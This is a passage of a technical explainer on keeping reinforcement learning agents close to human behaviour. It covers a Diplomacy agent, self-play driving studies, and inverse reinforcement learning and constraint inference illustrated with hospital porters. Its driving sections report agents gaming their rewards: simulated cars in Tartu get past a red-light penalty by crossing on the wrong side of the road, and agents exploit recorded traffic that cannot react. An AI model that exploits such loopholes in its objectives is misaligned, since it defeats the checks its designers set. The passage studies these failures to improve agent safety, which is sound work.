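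In Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe and can hardly win without supporting one another's moves. In the no-press version they can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. An earlier agent, DORA, trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full game unless the other players were copies of itself.

Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, subtracts an agent-first penalty from the value of each policy it considers. Its anchor is a model cloned from human games. During planning, it models some of the other players as keeping close to the anchor and others as playing more for advantage. It mostly uses a very small $\lambda$ for its own play, so it can depart from the anchor more freely than it predicts they will.

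The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people. Among the 43 players who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, far above DORA's 13%. Three expert players, who judged the games without knowing which agent was which, each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

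Starting from human play is not enough to keep an agent close to it. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began self-play with a cloned human policy but was not penalised for departing from that policy. The agent drifted away from human play as training went on and scored 15% against a mixed population of agents, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

A Diplomacy player can also follow people's conventions in order to beat those people. The tournament shows that an anchor helps an agent anticipate people, but not that it makes the agent treat them acceptably.

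### Half an hour of driving

Driving also has conventions, and an agent that misreads them can hurt someone. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human driving data an anchor needs.

The agents trained in a simulator that used recorded traffic scenes from Waymo. Each nine-second scene supplies a map, the starting positions of up to 32 cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and a destination for each. Copies of one policy controlled all of them. The task reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It did not reward obeying traffic rules or driving smoothly. Training ran for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

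The researchers cloned separate anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. They put the human distribution first and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + 0.075\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Cornelisse and colleagues trained the anchors only on records of Waymo's own vehicles, driven by experts. They chose these records because the data were the cleanest and because they had no guarantee of how well the surrounding motorists drove. The anchor therefore resembles the careful and competent driver of British law more than the typical driver, and the study provides little evidence of what would happen with an anchor fitted to ordinary traffic.

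The researchers tested each agent by having it control one car in 10,000 new scenes while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. They compared the agents with SMART, a traffic model trained by imitation on the whole Waymo dataset (about 52 days of scenes) and then fine-tuned.

| Human driving used | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road | Reached the goal with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
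| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Using thirty minutes of human driving data cut the agent's at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled the rate at which it left the road, so the share of scenes that ended well hardly changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to hit somebody than to touch the edge of the road. Most people would probably say it is a lot worse, but the task reward penalised both equally.

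Some of the anchored agents' off-road events may come from reproducing small errors in the records and maps. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' own movements, rounded to the actions available in the simulator, the cars left the road in 1.2% of scenes. Without the rounding, they still left it in 0.8%.

Ten minutes of data was too little. At-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, so other vehicles ran into the agent much more often. A collision counts as the agent's fault only if the other vehicle is in front of it and the agent is moving towards it. An agent that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind is therefore not counted as at fault, even though its braking helped cause the collision.

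The comparison with imitation is good evidence that practice in simulation can replace a lot of recorded driving. With 30 minutes of data, imitation alone had an at-fault rate of 12.5%. The last column of the table is less fair to SMART, because the self-play agents are given their destination, whereas Chang and colleagues describe SMART as predicting movements from the map and the traffic so far. An agent that isn't given the recorded driver's destination will often end up somewhere else without making a mistake.

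### Slower driving and gentler crashes

Without an anchor to human data, agents finished a scene in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for anchored agents. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 was worth 0.68 after 38 steps but only 0.53 after 64, and the task reward discouraged speed only through the risk of crashing. The unanchored agents also drove through narrow gaps where the anchored ones waited. Their position along the route differed from the recorded driver's by 13.3 metres on average, compared with 5.6 metres for anchored agents.

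Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated how violent the at-fault collisions were, using the change in the speed of the agent's car at impact:

$$\Delta v = \frac{m_{\text{other}}}{m_{\text{own}} + m_{\text{other}}} \times 1.1 \times v_{\text{closing}}$$

Here the $m$ terms are masses and $v_{\text{closing}}$ is the speed at which the two come together. If two equal cars close at 10 metres per second, each changes speed by 5.5 metres per second. Without human data, 23.3% of at-fault collisions involved a change of more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With an anchor, 2.0% did. There were also fewer collisions, so the number of these more severe crashes fell from roughly 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes.

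This is the study's most impressive result, but its figures need some care. The reported average change in speed for agents without human data is 2.10 metres per second, but the percentages reported with it imply an average of at least 2.4, so the two probably cover slightly different sets of crashes. The measure also describes the risk to people inside the agent's car. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the car's speed changes by only about 0.5 metres per second, which counts as a very mild collision under the formula.

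Slower driving probably explains much of the improvement. If so, a penalty for exceeding the speed limit, or a discount factor closer to 1, might have produced some of it without human data. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the anchor and tested neither, so it is unclear how much the anchor adds beyond these simpler changes.

### Recorded drivers who cannot react

In the replay test, the other drivers follow their recorded paths whatever the agent does. If it pulls out in front of a car, that car doesn't brake, so the test produces some crashes that would never happen on a road. The other drivers also never respond to the agent by getting annoyed, hesitating or taking advantage of its politeness.

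An agent can also learn to exploit traffic that never reacts. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents against recorded traffic instead of copies of the agent. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any anchored agent in the table. When the other cars were copies of the agent, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2%. A low collision rate among replayed drivers is therefore weak evidence that an agent can negotiate with real drivers.

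The researchers also tested their agents on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed the most other paths. The at-fault rate was 4.9% for agents without human data, 2.6% for agents with 30 minutes of it, and 2.7% for the imitation model. The researchers write that anchored agents keep their lead over imitation in these scenes "by the same margins", but in these figures the lead has shrunk to 0.1 percentage points.

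In another version of the same 200 scenes, the other cars did react, following a formula that kept them in lane and at a safe distance from the car in front. The at-fault rate was 3.8% without human data, 2.8% with 30 minutes of it, 3.6% with 3 hours and 2.2% with 30 hours, each with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The anchor helped less, and less consistently, than it did among replayed human drivers. This makes sense if the anchor helps mainly by adapting the agent to human habits, which the formula-driven cars don't have.

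The claim that 30 minutes is enough also applies only to demonstrations. The best agents trained on 50,000 scenes, or 125 hours of recorded traffic. The simulator took maps, starting positions and destinations from all of these scenes, using each real road user's position at the end of the recording as the destination. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten training scenes, the at-fault rate was 14%. Maps and starting positions are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, but a designer with only half an hour of recorded driving would get a much worse agent.

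All of these rates are far higher than would be acceptable on a real road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites estimates of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco and one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 90 metres in a nine-second scene, so an at-fault rate of 0.7% per scene is about one collision every 13 km. The comparison is rough, because the simulator counts every touch and the other drivers in it can't get out of the way, but this is almost 2,000 times the San Francisco rate. The tests would also miss most mistakes that take longer than nine seconds to develop.

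### A traffic model as the anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues used a small reference model that receives only the agent's observations. Chang and colleagues had already tried one with much more information in October 2025. Their method, SPACeR, uses a version of SMART trained on about 500,000 scenes, which observes the whole scene while the agent observes only its surroundings. They wanted realistic traffic for testing self-driving software, so the agents had to be human-like and fast. The agents are about a fiftieth of the size of the reference model and run about ten times as fast.

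SPACeR draws two signals from the reference model. One is the agent-first KL penalty. The other is a shaping reward for human-likeness, equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the action the agent took:

$$r_{\text{humanlike}} = \ln \tau(a \mid s)$$

The human-likeness reward and the KL penalty look similar but lead to different behaviour. Suppose 60% of drivers at a junction go ahead and 40% wait. An agent that copies this mixture gets an average human-likeness reward of $0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4$, or −0.67. One that always goes ahead gets $\ln 0.6$, or −0.51, so the reward favours an agent that exaggerates the majority, much as ethics shaping does. The KL penalty corrects this. The agent-first divergence equals minus the average human-likeness reward, minus the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how varied its choices are. This divergence is zero for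 the agent that copies the mixture and 0.51 for the one that always goes ahead.

In the experiments, the KL penalty accounted for nearly all of the effect. Chang and colleagues scored realism with a Waymo benchmark that compares simulated traffic with recorded road users' behaviour.

| Training signal | Realism score | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.70 | 14.4 m |
| Goal reward and human-likeness reward | 0.69 | 21.1 m |
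| Goal reward and KL penalty | 0.73 | 4.1 m |
| Crash and off-road penalties and KL penalty | 0.74 | 4.7 m |
| The same with human-likeness reward | 0.74 | 4.7 m |

Agents trained on the human-likeness reward alone became far less varied during training and ended up further from the recorded paths than agents trained on the task reward. A designer who uses a human model as a reward could easily conclude that human data don't help, when the problem is how the data are used.

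The reference model didn't have to be very good. Agents guided by one a tenth of the usual size scored 0.73 for realism, even though the model itself scored only 0.64. Cornelisse and colleagues found something similar with a reference model cloned from 30 minutes of driving. It got through only 37% of scenes cleanly when it drove by itself, but the agent it guided got through 97%.

The two studies got different results with simpler anchors. Chang and colleagues also tried a cloned anchor, trained on the full Waymo dataset, which raised realism only from 0.710 to 0.716. In the 2026 study, an anchor trained on 30 minutes of data raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725. That study trained for 20 times as many steps and used a different simulator and a stronger penalty, any of which could explain the difference.

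The realism score is an imperfect target. In one scene from Chang and colleagues, their agent got a low score for driving safely straight on when the recorded car had turned into a car park. In other scenes, sensor noise made recorded cars appear to collide, and agents that avoided the collision scored lower. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, the imitation model had the highest realism score, 0.755, but its at-fault rate was more than twice that of the agent with the 30-minute anchor.

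Chang and colleagues also used their simulated traffic to rank driving programs. The resulting scores agreed less with those from replayed traffic than the reference model's scores did. The researchers interpret this as a sign that their traffic reacts more realistically. That may well be true, but unrealistic traffic would also lower the agreement.

### Driving without any human data

Some researchers think agents don't need to be kept close to a model of human behaviour. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated self-play in a system called GIGAFLOW, without any human driving data. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The team reports that it also beat the best earlier systems on recorded scenes with human traffic.

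This record is much stronger than that of any anchored agent so far. The 17.5 years come from roads full of cars with the same policy, so they don't show whether the policy can drive acceptably among people. The results on recorded scenes are more relevant to that question, and suggest that an agent can learn to do so from a carefully designed reward.

However, that reward took work to design. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms, as well as random variation in the simulated world. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. For example, they reward cars for reaching waypoints, keeping to the centre of the lane, pointing along the road and moving forward. They penalise collisions, touching the edge of the road, running red lights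 and harsh acceleration. Much of this is human knowledge of driving, written down by people instead of extracted from their behaviour.

The Tartu agents fell well short of GIGAFLOW, and their failures show what such a list can miss. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that had to give way. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, and hiding the give-way line from the agents changed the outcome only once. The agents had learned their own convention for who goes first, and it usually favoured the wrong car. A human driver on the main road would expect priority and might not slow down.

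The agents also found a way around red lights. The simulator penalised a car for crossing the stop line, but the line covered only the car's own lane, so some cars went through on the wrong side of the road. A designer can fix that with another penalty. Failing to give way is harder to penalise, since Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general algorithm that determines whether a car has yielded. They suggest human data as one remedy. Larger networks might also help. GIGAFLOW's networks were about ten times the size of theirs, and its agents very rarely ran a red light, although its reward for traffic lights was, as far as they could tell, very similar.

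Written rewards have a clear advantage over the anchor in the 2026 study for rules that everyone can state, such as stopping at a red light. The inputs that Cornelisse and colleagues list for their agents include other road users and the shape of the road, but no traffic lights or stop signs. The anchor and the agent could therefore learn to stop at a red light only by using other stopped cars as a cue. It is simpler to include the light in the agent's inputs and penalise the agent for driving through on red.

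### Conventions and crashes

Drivers have conventions for who goes first at a narrow gap, how closely to follow and how fast to approach a junction. Several conventions could work in each case, but a driver is safe only with the one that others on the road expect. The human model that anchors the agent supplies these conventions. Half an hour of recorded driving can be enough to learn them because they come up constantly, and even a poor driver's records contain many examples.

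Crashes are the opposite case, because thirty minutes of expert driving almost certainly contains none, so a model fitted to it has no information about which mistakes cause them. The agent learns that from the task reward and from practice. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play produces many dangerous encounters that human driving logs rarely contain. SPACeR's results suggest that the task reward needs to cover little else in traffic simulation. Once the agents had an anchor, Chang and colleagues could remove the reward for reaching the goal, as long as they kept the penalties for colliding and leaving the road.

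The arrangement depends on a designer who can write the penalty for harm and a simulator that can produce the harm. It also needs an anchor whose errors the agent can't exploit, since closeness to an imitator doesn't guarantee good conduct. Simulated cars crash constantly at the start of training, so a driving agent soon learns what to avoid. On the hospital ward, a skipped check causes serious harm about once in 100,000 doses, so an agent could practise for a very long time without seeing a case. An anchor fitted to nurses who skip the check would also penalise the agent for making it. If the human distribution came first in that penalty, as in the 2026 driving study, the penalty would grow without limit as the agent approached checking every dose.

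## Inferring goals and limits from demonstrations

An anchor policy reproduces what people do without representing why they do it. If all the porters who carry medicine across a hospital avoid one corridor, an anchor trained on their movements will steer a robot away from it too. The porters may avoid it because the floor is wet, or because they prefer the café on the other route. The reason matters when conditions change, because a robot that had learned to avoid wet floors could use the corridor once it dried and take care around wet floors in other buildings.

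Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain what people did. Constraint inference assumes their goal is known and looks for the places or actions they were avoiding.

### Scoring whole routes

The Boltzmann formula in the first section gives the probability of a single action. Both methods commonly apply the same idea to a trajectory $\tau$, the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this maximum-entropy model to Ziebart and colleagues (2008). If every action has a predictable result, the probability of a trajectory is

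$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its total reward and $\beta$ again represents how reliably people choose the better option. The name comes from the fact that, of all distributions with the same average reward, this one is the most spread out, so it builds in the fewest extra assumptions.

A porter can take two routes from the pharmacy to a ward, one of 5 steps and one of 7, and each step reduces the reward by 1 point. With $\beta = 1$, the routes get weights of $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-7}$, so the porter takes the longer one about 12% of the time.

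Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards. The researcher chooses features, such as the number of steps and whether the route crosses a wet floor, and makes the reward a weighted sum of them. Training then adjusts the weights until the model predicts each feature as often as it appears in the demonstrations. If nine porters in ten take the longer route to avoid a wet floor, a model that penalises only steps predicts far too many trips along the short route, so training adds a penalty for crossing the wet floor. A penalty of 4.2 points fits the demonstrations. It makes the short route worth −9.2 and the long one −7, and this gap of 2.2 gives odds of nine to one in favour of the long route.

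### A corridor that nobody uses

If step costs alone influenced porters' choices, the probability that ten out of ten would take the longer route would be $0.119^{10}$, or about 6 in 10 billion. A simple explanation for all ten doing so is that the short corridor is off limits.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method. They argue that a simple reward plus a few hard limits often describes behaviour more briefly than one complicated reward does. Their method starts with a known reward and a model of the environment, and searches for the limit that would make the demonstrations most probable. With a set of limits $C$, the maximum-entropy model becomes

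$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')}\, \mathbb{1}_C(\tau')}$$

where $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if the trajectory respects every limit and 0 if it breaks one. A limit that the porters respected leaves the numerator alone. It can only shrink the denominator, by removing routes that nobody took, and it shrinks it most when those routes were attractive. Closing the short corridor raises the probability of the ten trips from 6 in 10 billion to 1.

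If there were also a third route of 12 steps that nobody took, ten porters would all ignore it with probability 0.935 once the short corridor was closed. Closing the third route as well would therefore make their behaviour only 7% more likely. A learner that accepted every improvement, however small, would end up forbidding everywhere that nobody went. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to add limits one at a time and subtract a penalty for each. Closing the short corridor raises the log-likelihood by 21.3 nats and closing the third route raises it by 0.07 nats, so a penalty of 1 nat per limit would keep the first limit and reject the second.

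Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Such recordings suit the method because the obstacle makes people take a longer path than they otherwise would.

The evidence is much weaker in the other direction. With no limit anywhere, all ten porters would take the short route 28% of the time, or 98% of the time if $\beta$ were 3. Records of them all doing so therefore contain almost no information about whether the long corridor is dangerous. Behaviour reveals a limit only where people must give something up to respect it, so it can't reveal a danger in a place they had no reason to visit.

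More records can even mislead the learner. Suppose 100 porters all took the short route. If the long corridor were open, the probability of this would be about 3 in a million at $\beta = 1$, so the learner would conclude that the corridor was forbidden. At $\beta = 3$ the probability would be 78%, and the learner would not need a limit to explain the trips. Whether the learner infers a forbidden corridor or porters who seldom make mistakes therefore depends on the value of $\beta$ that the researcher assumed.

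### A limit and a price

A robot that has learned a penalty of 4.2 for crossing the wet floor will take the long route when it is only two steps longer. If building work stretches that route to 12 steps, the robot crosses the floor, because doing so saves 7 points, which is more than the penalty. A robot that has learned a limit still takes the long route, and if the only way is across the wet floor, it doesn't deliver the medicine.

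Limits therefore avoid a problem with shaping rewards. In the pharmacy example, raising the reward for the medicine from 10 to 100 made it outweigh a penalty for theft. If training enforces a limit, no increase in the task reward makes a robot break it, because the robot no longer considers the forbidden route.

Researchers usually write this as a constrained problem. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action under the limit, the agent maximises its expected return subject to

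$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a limit is generally soft, because some trips can exceed the threshold as long as the average stays below it. Without discounting, if each crossing has a cost of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the robot may cross the wet floor on one trip in ten, and it will if that saves time. If costs are never negative, setting $\varepsilon$ to zero makes the limit hard.

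Soft limits are sometimes better than hard ones. For example, a porter would surely cross a wet floor if a patient's heart had stopped. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) presents a method that deliberately learns soft constraints, and its grid experiments set the penalty for violating one at 50 points. An agent that gives this penalty its full weight will still violate a constraint if doing so saves it 51 points.

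The demonstrations may not reveal whether people had a penalty or a prohibition in mind. A penalty of 10 points for crossing the wet floor makes the ten long trips 99.7% probable, and a prohibition makes them certain. No one could distinguish the two from ten trips, so the designer has to decide whether the agent may ever break the norm for a larger reward.

### Why one record has many explanations

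Many rewards fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding the same constant to the values of two routes doesn't change which is better. Potential-based shaping creates more ambiguity. It leaves the best policy unchanged, so someone who observes only that policy can't determine whether the reward includes shaping.

A problem arises when two rewards predict the same behaviour on the recorded trips but different behaviour on new ones. A penalty of 4.2 for a wet floor on the short route and a bonus of 4.2 for the café on the long one both predict that nine porters in ten will take the long route. In another hospital, a robot with the first reward would avoid wet floors, while one with the second would make detours past cafés.

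Inferred limits are ambiguous too. The short route has four squares between its two ends, and closing any one of them would explain the porters' behaviour equally well. Preferring fewer limits doesn't help, since each explanation uses only one. A robot that infers the wrong closed square and enters the corridor by a side door may cross the square the porters were avoiding.

A deeper problem is that behaviour alone can't separate people's goals from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this from four premises in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

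1. Records of behaviour, however plentiful, reveal only a policy, meaning how likely the person is to take each action in each situation.
2. The policy comes from two things together: what the person wants, and how they turn wants into actions, including their habits and errors.
3. If the observer assumes nothing about either, very different pairs produce the same policy.
4. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some wrong pairs are about as simple as the right one, or simpler.

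It follows that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to work out what somebody wants.

The two routes show why the third premise is true. A porter who dislikes walking and usually chooses well has a reward of −1 per step and $\beta = 1$. One who loves walking but usually chooses against their own wishes has a reward of +1 per step and $\beta = -1$. The product of reward and $\beta$ is the same for both, so each takes the short route 88% of the time. A third porter, who wants nothing and acts from habit, does the same. The fourth premise is plausible because reversing two signs hardly lengthens a description, and a list of habits could be shorter than a true description, which would have to cover the person's wishes and all their biases.

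Recorded behaviour often fits more than one plausible goal. A nurse who skips the second check on most doses may think it isn't worth the time, or may want to check every dose but forget when the ward is busy. A robot serving the nurse's goal would skip the check in the first case and always do it in the second.

### Assumptions, more errands and direct questions

Researchers can respond by making assumptions. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules out the porter who chooses against their own wishes. In constraint inference, researchers go further and assume the goal itself. These assumptions about people are often reasonable, but they need support from evidence other than the behaviour the model is explaining. If the assumed goal is wrong, the robot can infer a prohibition from what is only a preference. For example, if ten porters avoided a safe corridor because they liked to go by the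 café, the robot would infer that the corridor was closed.

Observing the same people on several tasks reduces the ambiguity. If the porters still take the long route when the café is shut, the café probably wasn't the reason. An errand that starts at the side door could show which of the four squares they avoid. But the explanation with both signs reversed predicts the same behaviour on every errand, so no number of tasks would rule it out.

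The remaining option is to use a different kind of feedback, such as asking the nurse. Her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it we have to assume that she is honest and knows her own reasons. But her answers should contain different errors from her work on the ward, since forgetting a check doesn't make her likely to say that checks are pointless.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about what can be inferred without such assumptions, so these replies don't refute it. But they show that the practical question is which assumptions to make and what happens when they are wrong. Recent methods rely on quite different assumptions.

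### Choosing how cautious to be

With few demonstrations, a learner may infer a limit that is looser than the true one. Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level, then aim to infer, with that confidence, a limit at least as strict as the true one.

They illustrate the idea with a driver changing lanes. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. Because $\phi$ is unknown, the learner keeps a probability distribution over its possible values and uses a cautious estimate from the low end. At 90% confidence, this is the value that $\phi$ has a 90% chance of exceeding.

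If eight people out of ten approved, and every value of $\phi$ was equally likely beforehand, this cautious estimate is about 0.58. If 80 out of 100 approved, the share is the same but the estimate rises to about 0.74, so more evidence justifies a looser limit. The actual method uses a neural network instead of a poll of drivers. The network compares the manoeuvre with the demonstrations and produces numbers that are used as the vote counts, so the confidence is only as reliable as the network.

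The researchers tested the method on five simulated robots and on two highway tasks based on recordings of human drivers. At 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except a pendulum, where all the methods struggled. When they raised the confidence level from 30% to 90% on one robot, both violations and reward fell. At 80% confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, and the violation rate ended below 20%. A designer can therefore use the method to find out whether to collect more data, which earlier methods didn't allow. But even 90% confidence leaves a one in ten chance that the limit is too loose, which is a high risk in a hospital.

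### Better-paying paths that nobody took

Many methods discover limits by letting an agent try actions and comparing the results with the demonstrations, so the agent may break the real limits while it learns. Others use existing records that may contain violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers the limit without such trials or records.

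Their method, CF-KKT, relies on an argument by contradiction. It assumes that the demonstrator took the best permitted path. If another path from the same point would have earned more, counting the best permitted way to continue from where it ends, that path must break a limit somewhere. Otherwise, the demonstrator's path wouldn't have been the best one permitted. In the hospital, the 5-step route would save two points, so something on it must be off limits.

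CF-KKT first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot's actions change its state. It then makes random changes to 24-step segments of the demonstrations and uses the model to predict the outcomes, so the robot never has to carry out the changed segments. A network learns to mark a changed segment as forbidden if it would have earned more reward than the original.

The other part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard way to describe the best solution to a problem with limits. Roughly, if a small change to the demonstrator's actions would have increased the reward, the demonstrator must have been at a limit that blocked the change. Neither part was enough on its own. When the network was trained only on the higher-reward paths, it rejected every recorded movement in the test data for all five simulated robots, and the cheetah robot broke no limits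 because it did essentially nothing. The network was too permissive for four of the five robots when trained only on the conditions.

The full method was compared with ICSDICE, which also learns from a dataset that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, the region CF-KKT marked as forbidden overlapped the true one by 71% on average, against 43% for ICSDICE. Overlap here is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which each robot broke its hidden limit.

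| Robot | Hidden limit on | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | CF-KKT with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Blocked ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| Cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on knowing the goal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network trained to predict it, violations rose by a factor of about two to six, and two of the robots did worse than with ICSDICE. Another version of the learned reward did much better, but its training used the slopes of the true reward, which a designer who didn't know the reward wouldn't have.

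The demonstrators were also programs built to be near-optimal, so the central assumption was close to true. With people, some porters would probably take a longer route out of habit, and the method would treat the better route as forbidden. Although CF-KKT inferred the limits without unsafe data, Zhang and colleagues then used those limits to filter a dataset that could include violations, and trained the robots' final policies on the filtered data.

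### Forty demonstrations from people

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) used demonstrations from people who steered simulated robots with a keyboard. There were four tasks, with 40 demonstrations for each.

Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations, rather than identifying a limit. They argue that some earlier methods judge whole trajectories too strictly because they multiply together the probabilities that each step is safe. If every step in a run of 100 has a probability of 0.99, the run gets only 0.37. Under SafeQIL, the agent receives the task reward in familiar states and a penalty of $\ln \phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones, in proportion to how familiar they are. Training also discourages it from valuing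 an unfamiliar state more highly than the closest demonstrated one. This gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states after leaving them.

The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, a standard algorithm trained on the task reward alone, and with VICRL, an earlier method that infers limits. Each cell gives the reward followed by the safety cost.

| Task | People | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
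| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Drive to buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

The people incurred no safety cost in any task, but every trained agent incurred some. SafeQIL's safety cost was 30% to 93% lower than the unconstrained agent's, but it earned less than half the people's reward in the first task and a negative reward in the last two. The averages are uncertain because each method had only three training runs. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's safety cost was larger than the mean.

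VICRL did best on the task where the limit was a simple boundary and the agent had to give up a lot of reward to respect it. That fits the lesson of the two corridors, though one task is weak evidence. On the first task, its cost was no lower than that of its base algorithm trained without limits.

SafeQIL combines safety and task reward in a single value, so it loses the protection that a limit offers. A state with $\phi = 0.01$ carries a penalty of about 4.6 points, which an agent could in principle accept for a large enough reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros chose this design to keep the agent from becoming too cautious to do the task.

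### Fifty examples of what to avoid

All these methods infer what is bad from demonstrations of people or programs behaving well. Examples of bad behaviour may be easier to collect. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) gives the example of drivers running red lights. Such recordings come with a judgement that something was wrong, which the action counts in ethics shaping lacked.

OSIL uses two sets of trajectories. The small one contains runs that someone has marked as unwanted. The large one is a mixture of safe and unsafe runs that all did the job well. Neither comes with rewards or safety costs, so the algorithm learns a cost function by comparing them. If $C(\tau)$ is the predicted cost of a run, the model's probability that the unwanted run $\tau_N$ is worse than the mixed run $\tau_U$ is

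$$\frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

Training raises this probability over many pairs. Some comparisons are wrong because the mixed set also contains dangerous runs, but the unwanted runs are worse on average. In a task where a robot circles between boundaries, the unwanted runs had a mean true cost of 248, compared with 130 for the mixed set. The agent then learns by behaviour cloning on the mixed set, with an added penalty for actions that the model predicts will lead to high cost later. The penalty's weight grows when the model predicts higher costs for the agent's choices than for the recorded ones. Burnwal and colleagues start from a problem with a strict threshold but train on a weighted sum, so in practice the method penalises predicted cost instead of enforcing the threshold.

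Averaged over six simulated tasks with 50 unwanted runs each, OSIL outperformed the best competing method on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, without losing reward. In the three tasks with speed limits, it did almost as well as a version that knew the true costs. In the circling task, its performance declined gradually with 20, 10 and 5 unwanted runs but stayed ahead of the other methods. It also stayed ahead when a fifth of the unwanted runs were mislabelled.

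Burnwal and colleagues based the marks on the benchmark's true costs, picking the unwanted runs at random from the most costly 30% that still earned a good reward. People marking recordings by eye would make different mistakes from random mislabelling, and might overlook a whole type of violation that they don't regard as serious.

OSIL also needs the unwanted runs to be bad in a fairly consistent way. When Burnwal and colleagues mixed runs that had only failed at the task with the dangerous ones, neither OSIL nor any of the methods compared with it learned a safe policy in the two tasks tested. A robot can fail to reach a goal by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, and fifty examples spread over all of these included too few dangerous runs to learn from.

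## Noise and shared error in human data

OSIL, the method that learns from unwanted runs, outperformed competing methods when a fifth of those runs were mislabelled. But the wrong labels were random, and random errors are the easiest to tolerate because they partly cancel out. People also make errors in the same direction, which averaging doesn't remove. To interpret human data correctly, a designer has to know how the errors arose as well as how many there are.

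### Five sources of error

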